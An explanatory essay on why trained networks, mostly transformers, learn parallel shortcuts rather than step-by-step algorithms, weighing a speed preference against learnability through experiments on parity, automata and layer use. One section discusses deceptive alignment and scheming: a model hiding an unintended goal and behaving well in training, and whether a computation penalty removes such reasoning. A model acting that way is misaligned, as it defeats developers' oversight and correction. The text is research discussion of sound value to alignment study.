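# Runtime cost or learnability: why neural networks learn parallel shortcuts instead of sequential algorithms

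## What does it mean for training to prefer fast computation?

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose constants, the weights, come from training rather than from a programmer. Many tasks have an obvious step-by-step solution, in which each step uses the result of the last. Networks trained on such tasks often compute the answer in a few wide parallel operations instead, or rely on a rule of thumb that is usually right. One explanation is that training favours computations that run fast. Another is that training has trouble finding step-by-step procedures, however fast they would run.

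Gradient descent sets the network's weights. It starts from random values, runs the network on a batch of examples and measures the error as a single number, the loss. It then computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and moves each weight a small distance downhill. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, L is the loss and η is the step size. A training run repeats this many thousands of times. Because the update uses only the local slope, gradient descent can't reach an excellent setting of the weights if no downhill path leads to it. The loss normally measures wrong answers and has no term for running time.

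Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer turns each input token (roughly, a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention gives each position a weighted mixture of the numbers at other positions, and a small feedforward network then transforms the result at each position separately. A layer processes all positions at the same time, but the layers must run in order because each layer's input is the previous layer's output.

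Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps in a computation. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures it by breaking a network into elementary operations with at most two inputs and finding the longest path from input to output. A thousand multiplications have depth 1 if no product depends on another. Adding n numbers has depth log₂ n, rounded up, because pairs can be summed simultaneously, then pairs of those sums, and so on. For one pass of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google language model, the paper gives an upper bound of 4370 + 8·log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. Doubling the number of tokens therefore raises the bound by only 8 steps.

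The rest of that total comes from the fixed network, mainly its stack of layers. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that a closely related measure rises with layer count across openly released models, with some exceptions, and has grown slowly in recent years. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's frontier models, including Astra, have depths within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

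A transformer can perform more serial steps than one pass allows by writing a chain of thought (intermediate steps written out before the answer), because each token it produces becomes input to the next pass. A sequential algorithm, in which each step needs the result of the step before, can therefore run across the layers or across the written tokens. Safety researchers track serial depth partly because reasoning too long for one pass has to go through text that people can read. This argument depends on a limit of the architecture, so it would hold even if training had no preference for speed.

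### Parity, computed two ways

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones and 0 if it has an even number. For example, the string 01101 has three ones, so its parity is 1.

The sequential algorithm keeps a single running bit, which starts at 0. It reads the string from left to right, flipping the bit at each 1 and leaving it unchanged at each 0. The bit takes the values 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, and the final 1 means that the count of 1s is odd. Each of the five updates needs the one before it, so a string of length T takes T dependent steps. This procedure is a two-state automaton, a machine whose next state depends only on its present state and the next symbol. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer with T layers can copy the procedure directly, with one update in each layer.

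The alternative is to count the ones and check whether the total is odd or even. The string 01101 contains three ones, and three divided by two leaves a remainder of 1. This method needs no running bit, and the order of the symbols does not matter. A single transformer layer can do it. Attention that weights every position equally gives the number of ones, up to a known scale factor, and the feedforward network converts the count into "odd" or "even". With two-input operations, summing 100 bits in parallel takes 7 sequential steps, while the running bit needs 100 updates.

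Another parallel method, which does not count, treats each bit as an instruction, either "flip" or "leave", and merges neighbouring instructions. The example string becomes leave, flip, flip, leave, flip. In the first round, the first pair merges into a flip, the second pair merges into a flip, and the last flip is carried over. In the second round, the two merged flips cancel into a leave. In the third, that leave merges with the carried-over flip to give "flip", which turns the initial 0 into a 1. The five symbols therefore take three rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can use this kind of merging to simulate any automaton with finitely many states, at a depth that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

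Merging reduces depth but saves hardly any work. On this string, it takes four merges, compared with five updates of the running bit. Whether one algorithm is faster than another therefore depends on the measure, and people writing about fast computation have used several. The 2022 post *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* distinguishes the number of steps a program runs on an average input, the number of gates in an equivalent circuit, and the circuit's depth. Runtime cost here means serial depth unless otherwise stated, because the running bit and the parallel methods differ most in depth.

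### Exact shortcuts and heuristics

Counting is a shortcut solution because it gives exactly the outputs of the sequential algorithm with far less serial depth. Liu and colleagues formally define a shortcut as a family of networks, one for each input length T, that reproduce the automaton's states on every possible input and whose depth grows more slowly than T. They add that the interesting shortcuts also have modest width. Without that condition, a lookup table would qualify, even though it would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries for strings of 100 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cap the size of their circuits for the same reason.

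A heuristic is a rule that is right on most training inputs but does not compute the target function. Much of the deep learning literature uses "shortcut" for misleading statistical cues, which are heuristics in this sense. An exact shortcut, by contrast, is a parallel algorithm that computes the target function correctly.

An exact shortcut and a heuristic can be hard to tell apart in a trained network. Suppose the training strings are 100 fair coin flips, so that more than 99% of them have between 35 and 65 ones. A network might count the ones perfectly but have learned which numbers are odd only within that range. It would score above 99% on fresh strings from the same source, but there would be no reason to expect the right answer on a string with 90 ones. Such a network has the design of the exact shortcut but has learned a heuristic. Liu and colleagues raise this possibility for their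 own trained networks, whose accuracy fell on unusual counts. High accuracy on familiar data is therefore weak evidence that a network has found an exact algorithm of any kind.

### Speed preference, learnability and the confound between them

Training has a speed preference if, among solutions that fit the data equally well, it tends to select the one that takes less computation to run, because it takes less computation. If a fast solution wins because it leaves more of the network free to get other answers right, then it fits the data better, and ordinary pressure for accuracy explains the result. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) similarly distinguishes speed that contributes to a model's reward from a bias towards speed that operates independently of reward. Only the independent bias is a speed preference in the sense used here.

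A solution is learnable if gradient descent reaches it from a normal starting point, with realistic amounts of data and time. Expressivity requires only that some setting of the weights computes the function. For example, a 100-layer transformer can express the running-bit algorithm for strings of 100 bits, but that doesn't mean any training run would find it.

Suppose someone trains such a 100-layer network on parity and discovers that it counts. This result fits a preference for speed, since counting has much less serial depth than the running bit. It also fits a preference for learnability. To count, the network has to get one attention pattern and one feedforward function right, while the running bit may need a hundred layers to be correct at the same time before the final answer improves. If the fast solution is also the easy one to find, the two explanations are confounded, and repeating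 the experiment cannot show which property led training to that solution. A test needs a case where only one property is present, such as a fast solution that is hard to find or a slow one that is easy to find.

There are other possible explanations besides these two. The network may be too shallow for the sequential algorithm. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained networks of 1 to 16 layers on sequences of 100 symbols, and those layers were too few to perform one update per layer. The shortcut may also occupy more of the weight space, so that randomly chosen weights that fit the data are more likely to implement it than the sequential algorithm. Or a heuristic may be right on nearly every training example, which leaves little error for gradient descent to correct. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and ruling out one of them does not establish that training prefers fast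 computation.

### The speed prior and AI alignment

The idea of penalising running time is older than the transformer and comes from the theory of prediction, where a prior is the set of weights a predictor gives to hypotheses before seeing any data. Ray Solomonoff's universal prior favours data that short programs can produce, however long those programs take to run. In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) objected that it therefore gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute.

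He had already set out his alternative in 2000. Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, started from the postulate that everything which takes longer than time t to compute should share a total probability proportional to 1/t. He then gave a procedure that samples from such a prior:

1. Toss a coin until it lands heads. If this took i tosses, set a budget of 2ⁱ steps.
2. Run a program whose bits are themselves coin tosses, drawn whenever the machine asks for the next one.
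3. Halve the budget each time the machine asks for a bit, and stop when the budget runs out.

Doubling a program's running time makes it half as likely to finish. For example, a ten-bit program that needs 2,000 steps finishes half as often as one that needs 1,000. Longer programs are also less likely to finish, because each additional bit has to be guessed correctly and also halves the time budget.

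Schmidhuber was writing about predicting data, including the history of the universe, not about how neural networks learn. His prior would also be impractical as a training method. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) showed in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* that neither his speed prior nor their own variant can be computed in polynomial time, the usual standard for a feasible calculation.

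The term later spread to AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. There it covers almost any training bias that penalises running time. The underlying worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model has a goal its developers did not intend and behaves well during training to protect that goal. Christiano (2018) posed an early version of the problem in *Open question*, asking whether the smallest circuit that solves a task could still contain a goal-directed process that predicts well only while doing so serves its own goals.

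*Musings on the Speed Prior* (Hubinger, 2022) describes the hope that penalizing computation would favor honest models over deceptive ones. Both have to work out how to do the task, but a deceptive model must also work out that doing the task serves its hidden goal, which takes extra computation. Carlsmith roughly estimated that, in a network with 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 serial steps, ten steps of this extra reasoning would use about 0.1% of the available computation. He thought this disadvantage probably outweighed any advantage the deceptive model gains from having a simpler goal, but that both effects could easily be lost in the noise of training.

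The explanation of parallel shortcuts therefore matters to people who hope a preference for fast computation will discourage deceptive models, even if they have no interest in parity. If ordinary training already selects against unnecessary serial steps, some of that pressure exists without anyone adding it. If networks instead learn shortcuts because sequential algorithms are hard to find, the shortcuts are not evidence of such pressure, and training would not penalize a deceptive model it did find for being slow.

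Even a genuine speed penalty might not discourage scheming. Hubinger records the objection that a model with memory could work out once that good behaviour serves its goal and store the conclusion. The penalty would then apply only to looking the conclusion up, which takes very little computation. A separate doubt is whether a few more steps matter much in newer models that reason at length in writing. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) guesses that the extra computation is unimportant for systems like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by trial and error to write long chains of thought. It gives a 75% probability that if such a model began training with a short passage of scheming in its written reasoning, a comparable amount of training would not remove the passage, even with a mild penalty on length.

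## What did the experiments on transformer shortcuts show?

Transformers can learn to carry out step-by-step procedures with far fewer layers than steps. Liu and colleagues proved that such shallow solutions exist for a wide class of procedures, then trained networks to see whether gradient descent would find them.

The procedures in these experiments are semiautomata. Each has a finite set of states, a finite set of input symbols and a rule δ for the next state, q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t). One example is the running bit for parity. Another is a walker on a row of nine squares who steps left or right, and stays put if there is no square to step onto. A larger one tracks the order of five objects as each symbol shuffles them, which takes 120 states, one for each possible order. In the simulation task, a network reads a string of symbols and has to output the state after every symbol.

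### How much depth does a solution need?

The merging method described above for parity works for any semiautomaton. The layers pass along tables that list where each possible starting state would lead. For a walker on a row of three squares, for example, the table for "right" sends square 1 to 2, square 2 to 3, and square 3 to itself. Merging two "right" symbols gives a table that sends every square to square 3. Each layer doubles the number of symbols a table covers, so 100 symbols take seven layers.

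Many semiautomata have even shallower solutions, whose depth does not grow with the length of the input. Liu and colleagues prove this for solvable semiautomata. By a 1965 theorem of Krohn and Rhodes, these break down into counters that wrap round at a fixed number and memory cells that an input can overwrite. A single layer can simulate each part, and the number of parts depends on the number of states rather than the length of the string. Parity is a single counter, and the walker needs only two layers, however long the row.

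The semiautomaton that tracks shuffles of five objects is not solvable, so a transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width could simulate it at every input length only if the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ were equal. Complexity theorists conjecture that they are not. The constant-depth result for solvable semiautomata originally used a different network for each input length. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) extends it to a single idealised transformer for all lengths.

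All of this concerns expressivity. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem proves that a decomposition exists without showing how to find it, and related search problems are extremely hard in the worst case, so gradient descent could easily have failed to find one.

### What did training find?

Liu and colleagues trained transformers modelled on GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, to simulate 19 semiautomata on random strings of 100 symbols. They drew new strings throughout training from more than 10³⁰ possibilities, so memorising strings would not have helped. The training labels gave the correct state at every position. For each semiautomaton and depth, they trained 20 networks and reported the best, because they wanted to know whether gradient descent could find a shallow solution at all.

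With enough layers, the best network passed 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind in all 19 tasks. Accuracy is the share of individual states that are correct, so 99% still allows an average of one wrong state per string. The table gives results for seven of the tasks, in percent.

| Task | Best run, 3 layers | Best run, 10 layers | Median run, 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching brackets nested up to four deep | 100 | 100 | 100 |
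| Walker on nine squares | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity | 99.9 | 100 | 94.5 |
| Three parities at once | 99.9 | 100 | 59.0 |
| Even shuffles of four objects | 49.1 | 99.1 | 74.1 |
| Even shuffles of five objects | 32.5 | 100 | 100 |
| All shuffles of five objects | 14.6 | 94.8 | 59.0 |

(An even shuffle is one that an even number of swaps can produce.)

The median column shows how unreliable training was. Some runs never found a good solution, and in others accuracy fell as training continued. One layer is enough to express parity, but the median one-layer network scored only 56.4%, barely above guessing, while the median 16-layer network scored 99.3%. The extra layers therefore probably helped by making a solution easier to find.

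Learnability also seems to have affected the results on the shuffling tasks. In theory, even shuffles of five objects are harder to compute in parallel than even shuffles of four, because only the four-object shuffles form a solvable group. Yet the best networks needed ten layers to pass 99% accuracy on four objects and only seven on five. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be because the five-object labels carry more information, since there are 60 possible states instead of 12.

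On the task with all shuffles of five objects, transformers needed 13 layers to pass 99% accuracy, almost twice the seven that merging requires. The trained networks also had feedforward layers of 512 units, whereas the merging construction in the proof uses more than 14,000 for this task, so the gap should not be attributed entirely to gradient descent.

To see which algorithm a network was using, the researchers looked at attention patterns in a four-layer network trained on the walker task. In the first layer, attention was spread evenly over earlier moves, as adding up the moves requires. In the last layer, some attention heads focused on the most recent time the walker had reached an end of the row. The walker's position is known exactly at that moment, so earlier moves no longer matter. These patterns match the researchers' two-layer construction well. However, they do not claim that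 the networks rediscovered their constructions in general, and they could interpret only a few simple models.

### Where did the learned solutions fail?

Liu and colleagues compared the transformers with an LSTM, a recurrent network that is sequential by design because it updates a running memory once per symbol. They trained both on 40-bit parity strings in which each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, then tested them on strings where the probability of a 1 ranged from 5% to 95%. The LSTM stayed perfectly accurate, while the transformers' accuracy fell sharply as the probability moved away from one half.

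The networks made most of their errors on strings whose number of ones was rare in training, as one would expect if they counted the ones but handled only familiar totals. They did worse on low totals than on high totals. In training, low totals occur mostly near the start of a string, so the networks may have associated them with early positions. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training improved accuracy on low totals considerably, which supports this explanation.

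Longer strings caused a similar failure in the transformers. Their accuracy dropped steeply beyond the training length of 40 symbols, while the LSTM, trained at the same length, was perfect on strings of up to 128 symbols for both parity and bracket matching. Random position shifts helped here too, but the transformers still did worse than the LSTM.

Another experiment went back to 100-symbol strings, but each position was labeled with the correct state only with some probability. The LSTM again had perfect accuracy. The transformers handled sparse labels on parity, but on shuffles of five objects their accuracy fell as labels became rarer. Removing labels gives training less feedback on intermediate steps without changing what a network can express or how much computation any algorithm needs, so this failure is one of learnability.

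The researchers got transformers to learn the step-by-step solution by combining a scratchpad, which is a simple chain of thought, with a recency bias, which makes attention favour nearby tokens. For the scratchpad, they placed the correct state after each input symbol during training, and at test time the network filled in the states itself, one after another. The recency bias helps because the sequential algorithm needs only the latest symbol and the latest state. With both changes, transformers handled unusual proportions of ones and longer strings as well as the LSTM did. The scratchpad alone did not improve performance on longer strings.

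### Did the networks choose the faster algorithm?

The networks in the main experiments were too shallow to run the sequential algorithm. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that each update pushes the state into a deeper layer. A 16-layer network that performs one update per layer can therefore process only 16 of the 100 symbols. The experiments show that gradient descent can find parallel solutions, but they cannot show that it would favor them over a slower sequential algorithm if the network could implement both.

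On the simplest tasks, a network may have been able to process the symbols in order, a chunk per layer. If each layer handled seven consecutive symbols, 16 layers would be enough for 100. Liu and colleagues point out that the required width grows exponentially with the size of the chunk, unless the network exploits some structure in the task. Seven bits have only 128 combinations, so a network might be able to use chunks for parity. Their five-object task used eight kinds of shuffle, so seven shuffles in a row have about two million combinations. The experiments did not test for chunking, but even a chunked solution would be much shallower than the sequential algorithm.

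The scratchpad runs without a recency bias came closer to offering a real choice between the sequential and parallel solutions. The training data supplied the correct previous state at each position, so the network had to perform only one update. Liu and colleagues note that a network can still ignore the scratchpad and learn the same parallel shortcut as before. If that happened here, a preference for speed does not easily explain it, because the sequential solution needed no more depth than counting during training. A long chain of dependent steps would appear only at test time, when the network has to write the states itself.

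However, poor performance on longer strings is only indirect evidence that the networks ignored the scratchpad. They might have used the written states but located them by position, with a method that failed at unfamiliar positions.

Training could select between the two algorithms only if the network could express both, either by having at least one layer per step or by carrying its state forward in some other way. Both algorithms would also have to fit the training data equally well and be reachable by gradient descent. Since two exact algorithms give the same answers, the researchers would need to look inside the trained network to tell which one it had learned.

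### Which algorithms do trained networks use?

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) examined the internal activations of transformers trained to track shuffles of three or five objects in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* Their main experiments used Pythia-160M, a small 12-layer language model, and strings of 100 shuffles with a label at every position. To trace the computation, they ran the network on two strings that differed only in the first shuffle. They then copied the activations for an opening stretch of one string into the network's run on the other, one layer at a time, and measured whether the final answer changed to match that of the string they had copied from.

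This test can distinguish the algorithms because they move information through the layers differently. In the sequential algorithm, each layer takes in one more symbol, while in merging, the length of the combined stretch doubles with each layer. The trained networks showed the doubling pattern. A second test, which used small classifiers trained to read the current state from each layer, gave consistent results. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. They caution that a network using an algorithm would show its pattern, but that the pattern doesn't prove the network uses that algorithm.

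Some networks used plain merging. Others first computed the total shuffle's parity (whether it was odd or even), which takes only a few layers, and then used merging to find the rest of the answer. Changing only the order of the training data could switch a network from one method to the other. The starting weights also mattered, as Pythia models tended to learn plain merging if they had already been trained on ordinary text and the parity-first method if they had not. Training a network to predict parity beforehand pushed it towards the parity-first method. Both methods have a depth that grows with the logarithm of the string's length, so a preference for low serial depth does not explain which one a network learned, and the path that training took is a better explanation.

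The results for three objects are more direct evidence against a strong speed preference. The group of permutations of three objects is solvable, so a network can compute the answer at constant depth by tracking whether the number of swaps is odd or even, along with a count of rotations that wraps round at three. Li and colleagues found no sign that their networks computed the whole answer this way. If training always selected the algorithm with the least serial depth, the networks should eventually have learned the constant-depth solution. The evidence is limited because merging 100 symbols takes only seven rounds, so the constant-depth solution may not have saved many layers.

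In one variation, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on strings of 10 shuffles before moving to 25, 50 and then 100. Even the smallest standard GPT-2 has 12 layers, so the models could at first process one shuffle per layer. Of five models, two ended with plain merging and three with the parity-first method. The two groups became distinguishable only at length 50, so the models could have learned a sequential solution in the first stage that later training replaced.

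*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact, theoretical account of training, though for simpler networks. In its task, a network reads k elements of a group, such as k rotations of a polygon, and outputs their combined effect. The paper proves that, under simplifying assumptions, a two-layer network learns this task in stages, picking up one mathematical component of the group at a time. A two-layer network has to combine all k elements at once, and the width this takes grows exponentially with k. For parity, the paper's construction needs (k + 1)·2^(k−1) hidden units, which is 96 for five bits and 5,632 for ten.

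Extra depth removes the need for this width. Marchetti and colleagues constructed a recurrent network that combines the elements one by one in k steps, and a multilayer network that merges neighbouring pairs in log₂ k layers. Because the two constructions use different architectures, they don't test which algorithm a network would learn if it could implement both. They show only that suitable weights exist. The researchers found partial evidence that trained recurrent networks resemble the sequential construction, but they did not determine when training leads transformers to learn shortcuts.

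The same difficulty arises with tasks that involve uncertainty. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) examined a small transformer trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process whose unseen state changes at random and influences each visible symbol. The exact method updates the probability of each hidden state one symbol at a time. The network closely matched a predictor that uses only the last eight symbols. It had only one layer, so it could not perform the updates one after another.

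Larger transformers still struggle with the hardest state-tracking tasks. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* trained models with 275 million parameters on programs from a benchmark called StateBench, which make 8 to 256 changes to a set of variables. When the changes included swapping variables, transformers did not fully learn the task even at the lengths they had trained on, while recurrent models called Gated DeltaNets did.

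This seems to conflict with the success of Liu and colleagues on shuffles of five objects, but their networks received a label after every symbol, and they reported the best of 20 runs. The StateBench models learned from a program followed by its final state. Their weaker result is therefore consistent with the earlier finding that transformers lose accuracy on this kind of task when labels are sparse. It could also reflect a limit on what those transformers can express, since the programs were up to two and a half times as long as the earlier strings and involved more than shuffling.

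## Does ordinary training put a price on computation?

The usual loss has no term for running time, so two networks that give the same outputs on the training data have the same loss, even if they compute those outputs differently. A standard transformer also does the same arithmetic for each token whichever algorithm its weights encode. If a 16-layer network has computed the parity of a string by layer 3, layers 4 to 16 still run.

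If training still favours computations with little serial depth, the reason must be something other than their shorter running time. In Carlsmith's terms, speed could be one of the "contributors to reward", or one of the "extra criteria" that training selects for independently of reward.

### Scarce layers

A fixed number of layers limits an algorithm's depth, and in the networks that Liu and colleagues trained, this limit ruled out one update per layer. Within the limit, however, an algorithm that occupies 15 layers is penalized no more than one that occupies three.

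Competition between tasks can make training favor computations that use fewer layers, even when the network has enough layers for longer ones. A language model uses the same layers to parse a sentence, recall facts and choose the next word. In an 80-layer model, a result that is ready at layer 10 can be used in the remaining 70 layers, while one that is ready at layer 75 can be used in only five. Finishing early could therefore lower the loss, and so contribute to reward in Carlsmith's sense.

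There is some evidence of such competition. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) trained small transformers on synthetic maths problems. Some had to predict both the question and the answer, and others only the answer. Questions are mostly unpredictable, so predicting them uses capacity without helping much with the maths. On the four problems the researchers inspected, the answer-only models used more of their layers to process the answer. They were also more accurate on longer multiplication and division problems (48% compared with 41%). However, the scarce resource may have been width, meaning how many numbers each position can carry from one layer to the next, rather than layers. The researchers suspect that language models are short of width too.

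### Weight decay

Most training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update. In its simplest form, it changes the loss to L(θ) + λ‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When two networks have the same outputs, the penalty favours the one with smaller weights. It is also central to explanations of grokking, in which a network switches to a general solution long after it has fitted its training data.

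Small weights and short running time are different properties, but the design of transformers loosely links them. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so that h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l). A layer whose weights are all zero leaves the stream unchanged and incurs no weight-decay penalty, while a layer that changes the stream needs nonzero weights, which are penalized. The penalty does not depend on order, so it is about the same whether two updates happen in parallel in one layer or in sequence across two.

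Weight decay may penalize late layers more than early ones. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple calculation. If each of L layers adds an independent vector of length 1, the stream has a typical length of √L, and the next layer needs an output of about that length to overwrite it. After 64 layers, that output must be about eight times as long as the first layer's. Csordás and colleagues point out that a model could compensate by growing the weights of its late layers, but weight decay discourages this. A sequential algorithm that ran through all the layers would then incur a larger penalty than a shortcut that used only the early ones. The penalty may be small in practice, since *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* suggests that networks probably produce the larger outputs with a separate scaling factor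 instead.

A theoretical argument connects the size of a network's weights to the amount of computation it does. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, studies a complexity measure for residual networks that scales each parameter by its influence on the output. A simplified version is R = Σ|θᵢ|·‖∂f/∂θᵢ‖. When R is small, most of the connections can be deleted at random and the rest rescaled, leaving about R²/ε² connections and an error of ε. Jacot proves a rigorous version of this and a bound in the other direction. Together they imply that minimising this measure would find a circuit whose size is at most roughly the square of the smallest possible.

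Circuit size counts every operation, so a loop that runs 100 times counts as 100 copies of its body. A bias towards small circuits would therefore penalize running time, measured as total work. It would do little to explain why a network merges instructions instead of updating a running bit, since merging saves hardly any work.

One half of Jacot's proof does penalise depth. It arranges a circuit's nodes in layers of size n₁, n₂ and so on, and gives the circuit a penalty of (Σ nₗ^(2/3))^(3/2). The penalty is 100 for 100 operations in a single layer and 1,000 for a chain of 100 dependent operations. Jacot thinks the exponent is probably an artefact of the proof or of his definition. He has not proved that gradient descent minimises the complexity measure, and ordinary weight decay penalises a different quantity.

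### Small effective depth and low rank

Some readers take two other results as evidence that gradient descent already has a bias towards shallow computation. The first is from *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, in which Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022) trained image classifiers with different numbers of layers and measured how early in the network the correct label could be read from the activations. For each layer, they averaged the activations of the training images in each class, then assigned every image to the class with the nearest average. They defined a network's effective depth as the first layer at which this rule's error rate is no higher than a chosen threshold.

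On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, networks with eight or more hidden layers all had an effective depth of about seven. But effective depth did depend on the data. In a ten-layer network trained on handwritten digits, it rose from five to ten when the researchers replaced 2% of the labels with random ones.

A penalty on depth would produce this pattern, but so would training without one. If each layer separates the classes as far as it can, the separation is complete at some layer and later layers have nothing left to correct. Galanti and colleagues also note that the effective depth is not necessarily the lowest possible. They measure the layer at which an answer becomes readable, and nobody knows whether these networks could have learned a slower algorithm with the same outputs. All the runs used weight decay, so they also cannot separate its influence from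 that of gradient descent.

The second result concerns rank, the number of independent directions in a matrix's output. *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2021) uses a continuous version called effective rank, −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ, where the sᵢ are the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its directions) scaled to sum to 1. Effective rank is low when a few directions dominate. "Simplicity" in the paper's title means that the features in the network's last hidden layer have low effective rank.

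Huh and colleagues sampled 4,096 random weight settings and found that deeper networks had features of lower effective rank before training. The difference persisted after training. In linear networks, it also appeared with optimisers that use no gradients, including random search. The researchers conjecture that low-rank solutions fill a larger share of the weight space as depth increases, an explanation that does not involve running time.

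One can read this as a bias against depth because a product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors, so a long stack of layers tends to lose information that a sequential algorithm needs. For example, a network that uses the hundredth symbol in layer 100 must carry that symbol intact through the 99 layers before it. This would put sequential algorithms at a disadvantage, but only because they are hard to build from stacked layers. The disadvantage should be smaller in transformers, where the residual stream carries information forward by default.

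One of Huh and colleagues' own experiments supports the view that depth makes networks harder to train. They trained networks to reproduce linear functions of different ranks. Shallow networks reached zero training loss, but deep ones did worse as the target's rank rose, and no optimiser or setting the researchers tried fixed this. A preference for speed cannot explain the result, because these deep networks did not fit the data.

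It is also unclear how general the low-rank bias is. *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks* finds that the bias requires weight decay and has only a marginal effect on test performance. *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* proves that an idealised form of gradient descent need not minimise rank in ReLU networks. Both papers study the rank of the weight matrices, while Huh and colleagues measured the rank of the features, so the findings can all be true.

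### How language models use their depth

Csordás and colleagues looked for long chains of computation in large language models, mainly Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time and measured what changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had little effect on the computations for later tokens, but it affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an early layer did. The late layers seem mostly to refine next-token probabilities rather than produce intermediate results for later use.

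If training penalised depth, one might expect easy problems to use fewer layers than hard ones. The researchers calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems, or with the number of facts that a question required the model to chain together. But the small transformers that they trained from scratch on maths did use more depth for later steps of a calculation. So ordinary training does not always suppress deeper computation, even without any reward for using it.

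Larger models did not minimise the depth they used either. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative position matched best, such as the middle layers of each model. A model that minimised depth would have done the smaller model's work in its first layers and left the rest unused. The larger Qwen model seems instead to have spread similar work over more layers, unlike the image classifiers, whose effective depth stayed the same.

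A network can use many layers without a long chain of dependent steps, because information can travel along the residual stream past any layer. If the layers were linear, a ten-layer network would be a sum of 1,024 paths, one for each subset of layers the signal could pass through. Suppose each layer changes the stream by a tenth of its size. The ten paths through a single layer then contribute 10 × 0.1 = 1, and the 45 paths through two layers contribute 45 × 0.1² = 0.45. The one path through all ten layers contributes 0.1¹⁰, or one ten-billionth.

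Real layers are not linear, but researchers who studied residual image classifiers similarly found that most of the computation behind a decision takes paths much shorter than the full network. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the loss of language models falls in inverse proportion to their depth, probably because many similar layers average out one another's errors. In the linear example, gradients travel back along the same paths, so an algorithm that depends on all ten layers would get almost no training signal at first. This learnability problem would exist even if training did not penalize computation.

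Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, attribute the weakness of late layers to where normalisation, a step that rescales activations to a standard size, is placed. Most current language models normalise the stream just before each layer. As the stream grows, each layer's contribution becomes small by comparison, so the late layers pass their input through almost unchanged.

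To test this, the researchers trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where normalisation took place. They could remove almost any layer after the first with little loss of performance when normalisation came before each layer, but it was mainly the early layers that were dispensable when it came afterwards. Both models had the same number of layers, so a preference for less computation would not explain why the pattern reversed.

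They then multiplied the normalised input to layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ, which slows the growth of the stream. In a 1-billion-parameter model, this lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 17.02 to 15.71. In a 130-million-parameter model, removing a late layer did more damage than before the change, which suggests that the late layers contributed more. The change saves no computation, so its success suggests that late layers are hard to train.

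The details of this explanation are in dispute. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that the same scaling concentrated computation in earlier layers rather than making more use of late ones. Models whose layers were added gradually during training used more of their depth, with or without the scaling. *LayerRoPE* (2026) tested networks of up to 512 layers and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. Sun and colleagues' scaling made networks worse beyond 96 layers, and the standard placement stopped helping after 256, but an older design, DeepNet, improved at every depth. How much a model gains from extra layers therefore depends heavily on how it is built and trained. None of these experiments tested whether better-trained late layers would lead a network to learn a sequential algorithm instead of a parallel one.

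### Adding an explicit price

Developers can add the penalty on computation that ordinary training lacks by minimising L + τN, where L is the ordinary loss, N is the number of steps the network takes, and τ is the penalty per step. Suppose a sequential algorithm takes 100 steps, a parallel one takes seven, and τ is 0.001. The parallel algorithm's penalty is 0.093 lower, so its total is lower as long as its ordinary loss is less than 0.093 higher. This advantage disappears when τ is zero, so developers can vary τ to test whether the penalty affects which algorithm the network learns.

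The penalty on N affects training only if the network can change N. N is fixed for one pass through an ordinary transformer, so the penalty is constant and its gradient is zero. Adaptive-computation designs, such as PonderNet, let a network learn when to stop, but Csordás and colleagues note that large language models have no explicit mechanism of this kind. Models that reason in writing vary the number of tokens they produce. In reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, developers can subtract a penalty for each token from the reward.

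An explicit penalty on computation may also affect what a network can learn. The penalty applies to extra steps from the start of training, but those steps bring no benefit until the network has learned to use them. A high penalty could therefore keep a network from discovering a sequential algorithm that it would otherwise have found and kept.

### The speed costs of scheming

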